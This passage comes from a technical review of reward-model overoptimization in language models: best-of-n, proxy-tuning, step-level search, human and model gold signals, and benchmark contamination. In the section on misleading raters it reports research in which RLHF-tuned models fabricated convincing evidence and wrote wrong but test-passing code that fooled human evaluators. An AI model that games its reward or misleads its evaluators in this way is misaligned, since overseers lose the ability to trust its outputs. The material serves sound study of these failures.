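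The two studies agree that ensembles help best-of-n but differ on whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues have the stronger evidence on that question, though it comes from reinforcement learning. Best-of-n might favor lists or long summaries less strongly than reinforcement learning does, since it can only choose from what the base model already writes.

### Holding back half of the preferences

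A check that takes fewer resources is to hold out some of the human comparisons, as with a test set. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then tuned language models to maximize the reward from models trained on one half and scored the results with models trained on the other. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

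The proxy and held-out rewards agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the held-out reward lower in every case. With larger reward models, this divergence began after more optimization. The held-out reward therefore reveals errors that come from the particular comparisons used to train the proxy.

This check can't expose errors that both halves produce. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two sets of reward models share the same pretraining data, so the check probably understates overoptimization.

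One of Bai and colleagues' examples shows what such an error might look like. In one answer to a question about how US presidential elections work, the respondent admits not knowing and suggests a web search. The other answer sounds authoritative but contains mistakes, such as saying there are 270 electors in all (there are 538, and 270 is a majority). The reward models strongly preferred the second answer. A researcher wrote it, which may have made it unlike anything in the training data, but a reward model trained on the other half of the data would probably have preferred it too.

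Their reward models were also less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly, partly because such responses are close in quality. But to locate a peak, a gold model has to compare good responses with slightly different good responses, which is where it is least reliable.

The WebGPT team compared a held-out reward model's predictions with human preferences for answers selected by best-of-n. The two matched well up to n = 64, where people preferred the selected answer to an unguided one 68 percent of the time. The team expected the held-out model to overestimate human preference at a large enough n, because best-of-n would exploit its errors too.

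### Using more than one gold model

Some recent studies score the same outputs with several models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) follows language models through tuning and rates them with both the reward model used for tuning and a common gold model. For one system, the reward model's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the later version would beat the earlier one 72 percent of the time when judged by the reward model, but only 15 percent of the time when judged by the gold model. The paper calls this a divergence between proxy and reference and does not claim that human readers would see a decline.

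A second gold model can show whether a conclusion depends on the first. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects responses by best-of-8 with its trained reward models, then scores the selected responses with two outside reward models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The two outside models come from different developers, but both build on Llama 3.1, so they may share errors.

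Adding more judge models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is worth about as much as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading language models from different companies on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs. At that correlation, six judges are worth about 1.9 independent ones, close to the paper's estimate of 1.88. Adding five open-weight judges, which shared fewer errors with the first six, raised the estimate to 3.83.

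Choosing the most accurate models doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of specialized decision models were correlated with those of language models.

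These correlations come from ordinary outputs and change under optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of outputs diverged as reinforcement learning went on, especially if the models came from different pretraining runs. Growing divergence between gold models' rankings is therefore a useful warning sign. Rankings that stay similar are only weak evidence of quality, because the models may share an error.

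### Human ratings as the gold signal

The first curves of this kind for language models used human judgments as the gold signal. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tuned models to different degrees against a reward model for summaries, then asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

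They also ran best-of-n up to n = 2,048 with several reward models and with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they optimized for ROUGE than when they optimized for the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from supervised models. On summaries from models tuned with human feedback, its agreement dropped to about 50 percent, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with labelers 62 percent of the time. A metric can therefore stop working as a gold signal on the outputs that a study of overoptimization needs to score.

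Human ratings are noisy and expensive. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. A study needs about 2,000 comparisons at each setting to distinguish a true win rate of 68 percent from one of 65 percent with reasonable confidence, so noise can easily hide a slight decline past the peak.

People can also reward superficial features. After Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the labelers' preference for the tuned models' summaries over the references dropped by about 5 percent. The WebGPT team saw a similar risk in their procedure, which encouraged the system to support its answers with sources that labelers would find convincing, even if those sources gave a one-sided picture.

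### When optimized text misleads the raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

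Wen and colleagues tuned 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one based on people's judgments of arguments for that task. For programming, the proxy reward was passing the two easiest tests, which resembled how people in a pilot study had checked programs. 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students evaluated outputs from before and after tuning, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program.

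| Task and proxy | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific proxy, the raters ended up wrong more than 50 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

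The evidence points to the proxy, rather than careless raters, as the cause. Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after tuning, and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. Most individual raters got worse, with the share ranging from 71 percent for the task-specific reading proxy to 90 percent for programming. When Wen and colleagues tuned models directly for correctness, the models became more correct, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

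The tuned reading model made more consistent arguments and fabricated more convincing evidence. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed all the tests that raters wrote. One of these programs passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but often failed the first test a rater tried.

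Raters with hours instead of minutes might have caught more of these errors. Guidance may also mislead people less than tuning does, since best-of-n can't produce a style of argument that the base model never uses. But some of the base model's wrong answers will be more persuasive than others, and a proxy based on hurried ratings will select the persuasive ones more often as n grows. Human approval could then keep rising while accuracy stays flat. Wen and colleagues could detect this failure only because they could check the answers to both tasks without relying on the raters.

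## Tests on tasks with checkable answers

If a task has known answers, a study can detect failures that human raters and reward models miss. The guide uses a learned score to select or steer the output, and a separate program then marks the result right or wrong using information the guide was not given.

The meaning of a pass depends on the checking program. An answer key checks only the last line of a solution. Unit tests run code on sample inputs, so a pass shows only that the code works on those inputs. A proof checker checks every step of a formal proof, so a proof that passes is correct. Answer keys can contain mistakes, but these are the same at every guidance strength, so they are unlikely to create a peak.

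### An early peak at 400 samples

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and labeled each by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels, and at test time it picked one solution from many.

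With 6 billion parameters in each model, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The average score of the selected solution can only rise with the number of solutions, so the drop in accuracy is overoptimization. By the best-of-n formula, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 5 nats.

The verifier was trained to predict exactly what the test measured, so a mismatch between its training target and the researchers' goal can't explain the fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They got better results by taking a vote among the final answers of several top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. Sriraman and Block's method of choosing at random from a top fraction similarly limits the influence of the single highest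 score.

A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, an encouraging result for small guides. But Cobbe and colleagues generally tested verifiers with 100 solutions per problem, far fewer than the number at which the 6-billion-parameter verifier's performance peaked. The result therefore doesn't show whether smaller verifiers start to fail at fewer solutions than larger ones.

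### Four reward models at n = 8,192

Huang and colleagues accompanied their theory of best-of-n with an experiment on three sets of questions: the GSM8K test problems, about 200 college math and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and 512 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They drew about 20,000 responses to each question, which for GSM8K alone comes to some 20 million per base model, far more than people could grade. They then applied best-of-n to 50 random subsets of each question's responses and checked the selected answers.

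The four reward models were OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ARMO-RM, which builds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a base model with 3.8 billion parameters, at n = 8,192. It compares best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism, the method that caps how much more frequent any response can become. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy from the unguided model, with its standard error.

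| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |
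| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. For example, a change of −5.6 percent lowers an accuracy of 80 percent to 75.5 percent.

On GSM8K, Phi-3-Mini did worse with guidance from the smallest reward model than with no guidance, by about five standard errors. The same percentage fall on MMLU is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Size alone doesn't explain which reward models worked. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-RM gave almost twice the gain of the much larger ARMO-RM, a difference well outside the error bars.

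The pessimistic method clearly beat best-of-n in only one of the table's twelve comparisons, GSM8K with OASST. The other differences are about one standard error or less. Both methods answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question might detect smaller effects.

The pattern was similar for the other base models, all of which are larger than the OASST guide. At n = 8,192, OASST lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3-Small, 4.4 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B. On MATH, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 20 percent, with a standard error of 8. With ARMO-RM as the guide, Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy rose by 64 percent.

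Assuming independent errors, pessimism and best-of-n differ by more than two standard errors in six of the 44 comparisons across the four base models. Five of the six favor pessimism, all with OASST as the guide. The sixth favors best-of-n, which improved Mistral-7B by 64 percent on GSM8K with ARMO-RM as the guide, compared with 53 percent for pessimism. Pessimism caps the guide's influence, which limits the harm from a bad guide but can also lose some of the benefit of a good one.

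The comparison also favors pessimism because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting but left best-of-n at n = 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is chosen well. Their curves for OASST on GSM8K show why: as n grew, accuracy first rose above the unguided level and then fell below it, while the proxy reward kept rising.

For one GSM8K problem, they also plotted each reward model's scores for correct and incorrect responses. ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a correct response, so best-of-n would select a correct answer at large enough n. Yano and colleagues describe this same comparison between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers.

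### Why right-or-wrong scoring suits best-of-n

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time. To be right every time, a guided system only has to make correct responses five times as frequent. Ten samples include at least one correct response 89 percent of the time, and twenty samples 99 percent. All correct responses count equally, so there is no benefit in searching for a better one. A small number of samples is therefore enough, which also limits the chance that the guide selects a rare response it scores far too highly.

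The task is harder when responses are graded on quality. Suppose one response in 10,000 is an exceptionally clear proof, and the ideal system would give it 1 percent of the time and ordinary correct answers otherwise. The proof must become 100 times as frequent, so best-of-n needs at least 100 samples. However, the average increase in frequency across the ideal system's responses is only about sixfold. The guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism depends on this average, while the guarantee for best-of-n depends on the largest increase. With right-or-wrong scoring, the average and the largest increase can be the same.

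Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why the two methods so often tied, and they expect a larger difference on a test that also grades the proofs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that best-of-n would do as well on open-ended writing. It also shows that best-of-n with a poor guide still does badly at large n, even when the scoring favors it.

### Search that scores each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a system can discard bad partial solutions early. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested such a model on 500 MATH problems, with a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model and a budget of up to 256 solutions. Its beam search works like chunk-level beam search, but each chunk is a whole step of the solution.

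Beam search beat best-of-n at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, beam search's accuracy fell as the budget grew, but best-of-n's did not. Beam search did better than best-of-n on the next two levels, and no method made much progress on the hardest. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, while others had only one or two steps. A more powerful search that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worst at a given budget.

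Best-of-n may have held up partly because the researchers chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score, so one overrated solution could lose to several that agreed on another answer. They had also tried training the process reward model on human-labeled solutions written by GPT-4, but even best-of-n easily exploited the resulting scores. They attribute this to differences between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's. A guide trained on one model's outputs may therefore be unreliable for another.

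In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) guided two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct. When a process reward model guided the search and one solution was returned, coverage on GSM8K was more than 20 percentage points higher than with unguided sampling. With 32 solutions, it was about 5 points lower on GSM8K and nearly 30 points lower on MATH. They also traced the failed searches that used another type of verifier and found that 77 to 89 percent had discarded every promising partial solution at some step.

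Coverage overstates how useful unguided sampling is in practice, because someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32. The results therefore do not show degradation for a user who receives one answer. A second experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to showing overoptimization. They kept eight partial solutions at each step and increased only the number of candidates the verifier chose from. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

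The PaLM 2 experiment found the decline on easy problems, while Yu and colleagues found the largest losses on hard ones, but the two studies made different comparisons. On easy problems, the base model is usually right, so stronger guidance can turn many correct answers into wrong ones. On hard problems, few partial solutions are promising and the verifier can easily discard them all, whereas each of 32 independent attempts can still succeed.

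Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, compared guiding the same beam search by the base model's confidence in its own text and by scores from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They tested three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. As the beam widened from one to four, guidance by confidence lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and barely changed it for Qwen. Guidance by the process reward model raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. Llama's loss is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the gains are better established than the losses.

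They also derive a maximum useful number of candidates:

1 + exp( (quality gap)² / (2 × (noise)²) )

The quality gap is how much better a correct candidate is than an incorrect one, and the noise is the standard deviation of the scoring errors. If the gap is 2.33 times the noise, the formula gives a maximum of about 16 candidates. However, it assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many there are. If the share of correct candidates stayed constant, accuracy could keep rising with the same normally distributed noise. The widest beam tested had 16 candidates per step, so the experiment doesn't show where guidance by the process reward model would peak.

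Wide beams can also hurt larger models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply for the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam size exceeded two, and leveled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B. These results don't separate the effect of a poor score from other harms of discarding text early. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares reward models by their average best-of-n accuracy over five values of n from 8 to 128, which doesn't show how accuracy changes with n.

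### Programs that pass weak tests

In code, the proxy can be a set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes. It used the original tests of two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the proxy and a much fuller set of tests for the same problems as the gold signal. A false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the fuller set.

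One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One false positive wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. If Stroebl and colleagues had used the original tests both to select and to grade the programs, they would have counted every false positive as a success.

Weaker base models produced false positives more often. For several of them, even unlimited attempts would not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The reason is that repeated sampling can't make accuracy exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes the same limit for reward models that label answers right or wrong. For a single problem, accuracy at large n approaches

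c × (1 − m) / (c × (1 − m) + (1 − c) × f)

where c is the share of the base model's answers that are correct, f is the share of wrong answers that the guide accepts, and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects. With c = 0.2, f = 0.1 and m = 0, the limit is 71 percent. The paper concludes that rejecting correct answers only slows progress. This is true if the guide accepts no wrong answers, but otherwise such rejections lower the limit too. In the example, rejecting half of the correct answers reduces it to 56 percent.

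This kind of limit makes the accuracy curve level off but not fall. The curve can fall if a wrong program does more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, zero if no program passed, and a penalty for a false positive. With a penalty of 4 points, the best cap on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models tested.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 70 of 100 problems are easy and 30 are hard. On the easy problems, each attempt is correct 90 percent of the time, and wrong programs always fail the tests. On the hard problems, each attempt is correct 1 percent of the time and a false positive (wrong, but passes the tests) 3 percent of the time.

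| Maximum attempts | Correct programs | False positives | Points with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 | 0.9 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 69.9 | 1.8 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 71.4 | 4.2 | 54.8 |
| 100 | 77.4 | 22.1 | −11.1 |

The first few attempts solve the easy problems. Later attempts are almost all on hard problems, where a program that passes is three times as likely to be wrong as right. The number of correct programs keeps rising, so readers of a study that reported only this number would see no failure.

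False positives are also the main problem for models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. In *OSReward* (2026), false positives made up 88 percent of these judges' errors on the OSWorld benchmark. The judges' accuracy dropped from 76 to 57 percent for tasks of more than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots can't confirm that an agent completed a long task.

### Adding logits on math and factual questions

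Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning with 7-billion-parameter guides and a guidance weight of 1. The table shows their results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, in percent.

| Task and guide | Unguided | Guide alone | Guided | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chat model | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K, tuned on GSM8K | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| TriviaQA, tuned on TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
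| CodexEval, code model | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000, code model | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

With guides tuned for the task, proxy-tuning closed 98 percent of the gap to direct tuning on the trivia questions and 76 percent on the math problems. Guidance did not lower the large model's score on any task. But on DS-1000, a set of Python problems, the guided model did worse than the small guide alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model's general training adds little once a small model has specialized in code. Both code scores count a problem as solved if any of ten programs passes, which is more generous than grading a single answer.

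On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, guidance raised the 70-billion-parameter model's share of truthful answers from 60.0 to 92.3 percent, above the directly tuned model's 85.8 percent. The share of informative answers fell slightly, from 93.6 to 92.8 percent. When Liu and colleagues increased the guidance weight from 0.2 to 2.0, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at a weight of 0.4. They suggest that strong guidance makes the model decline to answer more often. Declining avoids falsehoods, so a study that measured only truthfulness would miss the drop in informativeness.

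A guide can help even if it is much less accurate than the base model. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, a guide that scored 37.2 percent raised GPT-3.5's score from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. The setting favored the guide, however, because Liu and colleagues trained it on articles retrieved for the test questions.

The low unguided scores make degradation hard to detect. An untuned model often continues the text of a question instead of answering it. A guide can raise such a model's score just by making it answer, even if it also makes the reasoning worse. The guides tuned on GSM8K led the large models to put the final answer after a fixed marker in more than 99 percent of responses.

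*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect deliberately, with a small reward model as the guide. The method draws four responses and starts from the one with the highest reward. It then repeatedly cuts the text at a random point, regenerates everything after the cut, and scores the new version. It always accepts a version with a higher reward and sometimes accepts one with a lower reward. This raised one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on tasks with checkable answers from 39.8 to 55.7 percent. The method improved all five base models tested, and the size of the reward model made little difference.

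Small guides can therefore greatly improve accuracy, especially for a base model that doesn't yet answer questions reliably. The clearest evidence of harm in these experiments comes from best-of-n with OASST at large n. The 2026 work on intermediate proxies found that proxy-tuning can also do harm.

### What a correct final answer leaves out

Grading against an answer key gives credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Two arithmetic mistakes can cancel, and a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Cobbe and colleagues note that some of the solutions they labeled correct had flawed reasoning. Their verifier learned to reward such solutions and the test counted them as successes, so the proxy and the gold signal shared this error. If guidance had made the reasoning worse without changing the answers, accuracy would have stayed the same.

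A program that passes every test can still be hard to read or maintain. Stroebl and colleagues compared correct programs with false positives, which pass weak tests but are wrong, on naming, comments, and the length of lines and functions. The false positives were worse on all these measures, so they were less readable as well as wrong.

Accuracy also doesn't measure tone or safety. With the chat model as guide, proxy-tuning closed only 53 percent of the gap on GSM8K, but 97 percent on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions. It also reduced the share of toxic responses on ToxiGen from 67 percent to zero. A math score alone would not have shown either improvement, nor would it show that a guide had made answers ruder or more dangerous without affecting the arithmetic.

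Open-ended quality is harder to measure precisely. Huang and colleagues also compared their two methods on 128 open-ended prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Because judging was expensive, they ran five repetitions per prompt instead of 50, and the results were too noisy to show which method was better.

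## Benchmark contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A program that checks answers can't detect whether the model worked out an answer or reproduced it from memory. Training on similar problems isn't contamination. For example, GSM8K has separate training problems, and a guide can be trained on those without making the test invalid.

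### Which model saw the test

If the base model has firmly memorized an answer, nearly every sample contains it. Best-of-n then returns the right answer whichever candidate the guide prefers. Such items raise the unguided score and hide both the benefit and the harm of guidance.

Proxy-tuning steers a base model using the difference between the logits of a small model's tuned and untuned versions. If the small model was trained on the test before tuning, both versions have memorized the answers, and much of the effect cancels out in the subtraction. If it was trained on the test during tuning, the difference steers the base model towards the memorized answers. Guidance then looks helpful on the benchmark even if it makes answers to new questions worse.

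A reward model that has seen a benchmark's answers can reject wrong candidates there that it would accept on new problems. In the earlier example, the guide accepted 10 percent of wrong answers, which limited accuracy to 71 percent at large n. If memorization of the test cuts that share to 1 percent, the limit rises to 96 percent. Overoptimization may also begin at a much larger n on the benchmark than on new problems, or not appear in the tested range.

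Contamination can also affect the choice of guide. The RewardBench team reported that about 5,000 prompts in the training data for *Skywork-Reward* (2024) might overlap with RewardBench, a test of reward models. The Skywork developers then retrained their models on 77,000 of the original 80,000 pairs. Anyone who picks a guide by its RewardBench score risks picking one that was trained on some of the test's prompts.

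### Two illustrations

In these invented examples, the base model has memorized 40 percent of a benchmark's items. Without guidance, it correctly answers 98 percent of the memorized items and 60 percent of the rest.

| | Memorized items | Other items | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 98% | 60% | 75.2% |
| Guidance harms only the other items | 98% | 50% | 69.2% |
| Guidance harms only the memorized items | 80% | 60% | 68.0% |

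When guidance harms only the other items, the benchmark score falls by 6 points, but accuracy on new tasks falls by 10. The contrast is larger in relative terms, which Huang and colleagues report, because the benchmark score falls by 8 percent and accuracy on new tasks by 17 percent.

When guidance harms only the memorized items, the score falls by 7.2 points, even though answers to new questions get no worse. The score for the whole benchmark doesn't show whether guidance harms those answers too.

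If guidance doesn't change results on the memorized items at any n, the benchmark curve is a flatter version of the curve for new tasks. The peak and the start of degradation stay at the same n but are harder to see. With 80 percent of items memorized, a 10-point fall on new tasks would be a 2-point fall on the benchmark. If guidance does change results on the memorized items, the peak can also move.

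Some evidence suggests that random sampling easily disrupts a model's recall of memorized answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. When the models always chose the most likely token, scores jumped at around 100 copies. Sampling at a temperature of 1, which sometimes selects less likely tokens, roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions were affected most, since each extra token is another chance to depart from the memorized text.

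Token-level guidance also changes the probabilities at every step, so it might disrupt recall in the same way. But the temperature result may not carry over, because raising the temperature flattens all the probabilities while a guide favors particular tokens, and because these models were tiny.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measures contamination with a newly commissioned test, GSM1k. Human annotators wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models, matching GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. People asked to spot the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 22 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected by chance. They also solved about as many problems from one set as from the other in 15 minutes. Two models released before GSM8K each scored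 about the same on both sets.

The table shows some of the results, in percent correct. The last column gives the gap under a second prompt, whose solved examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) | Gap, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, 4k version | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
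| Phi-3-Mini, 128k version | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

Two of these models served as base models in the guidance experiments on GSM8K. Phi-3-Mini lost accuracy under the OASST reward model. Its gap changes with the prompt and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it may or may not have memorized part of the test. If it did, the true loss could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues guided by proxy-tuning, shows no clear gap. Contamination of the base model is therefore an unlikely explanation for its gains. (It scores far higher here than its 9.6 percent in their experiment, probably because Zhang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt.)

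Math-Shepherd is the closest thing to a documented leak through a reward model. Its developers tuned it with reinforcement learning against a reward model that scores reasoning steps. It has one of the largest gaps, yet it gives the text of the GSM8K test a fairly low probability, which would be unusual if it had memorized the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model leaked information about correct solutions, even though the tuned model may never have seen the problems.

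A gap can also have other causes, such as developers choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K. Models that gave the test text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. The leading models of 2024 had little or no gap.

### Random rewards and unfinished questions

Contamination became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning in 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned models on math problems, where the reward is normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When they assigned rewards at random, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

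On the 2024 edition of AIME, a math competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the models' training data ended, the rewards that did not use the true answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had been trained on the older tests. They gave models the first 60 percent of each question's text and had them continue it. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 percent. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 percent of the questions and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, neither model completed any questions, and Qwen answered only 2 percent correctly. Completion rates also depend on the length of the excerpt. With 80 percent of the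 text, even Llama completed a tenth of the AIME 2025 questions, presumably by guessing the ending.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have seen them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers.

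The truncated questions are strong evidence of contamination. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains, because long decimal calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in more ways than being new. Shao and colleagues favor another explanation, in which a detail of the training algorithm reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning, and the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for answers without it.

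*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues against contamination, because the data sets it used for training are not among Qwen's listed sources. This argument addresses only overlap between the two sets of training data, and the test could still have been in Qwen's. Both explanations could be true, since a training algorithm that reinforces existing habits would also reinforce recall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open.

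Best-of-n guidance with random scores can't produce gains like these, because it is the same as unguided sampling. Token-level guidance might, because it can change a model's format or style and so bring out answers the model has already learned. A useful control would be a second guide of the same size, tuned on random labels. If it raised the score almost as much as the real guide, the gain would be weak evidence that the real guide can recognize a good answer.

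### Newer models

Contamination was still a problem in late 2026. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four pretrained models on 20 benchmarks. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out another test question in full, with its options and reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

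Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake, and 80.1 percent of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 percent of HumanEval and 0.8 percent of GSM8K. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2 to 17.2 percent. The lower score is a lower bound on ERNIE's ability, because the model could probably have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them.

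A benchmark can be contaminated even if its leak rate is low. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1 percent of HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but fuller tests. The rate was probably low because HumanEval+ has its own reference programs and Qin and colleagues required an exact match. Regrading programs with fuller tests, as Stroebl and colleagues did, catches incorrect programs but can't show whether a model remembered a correct one.

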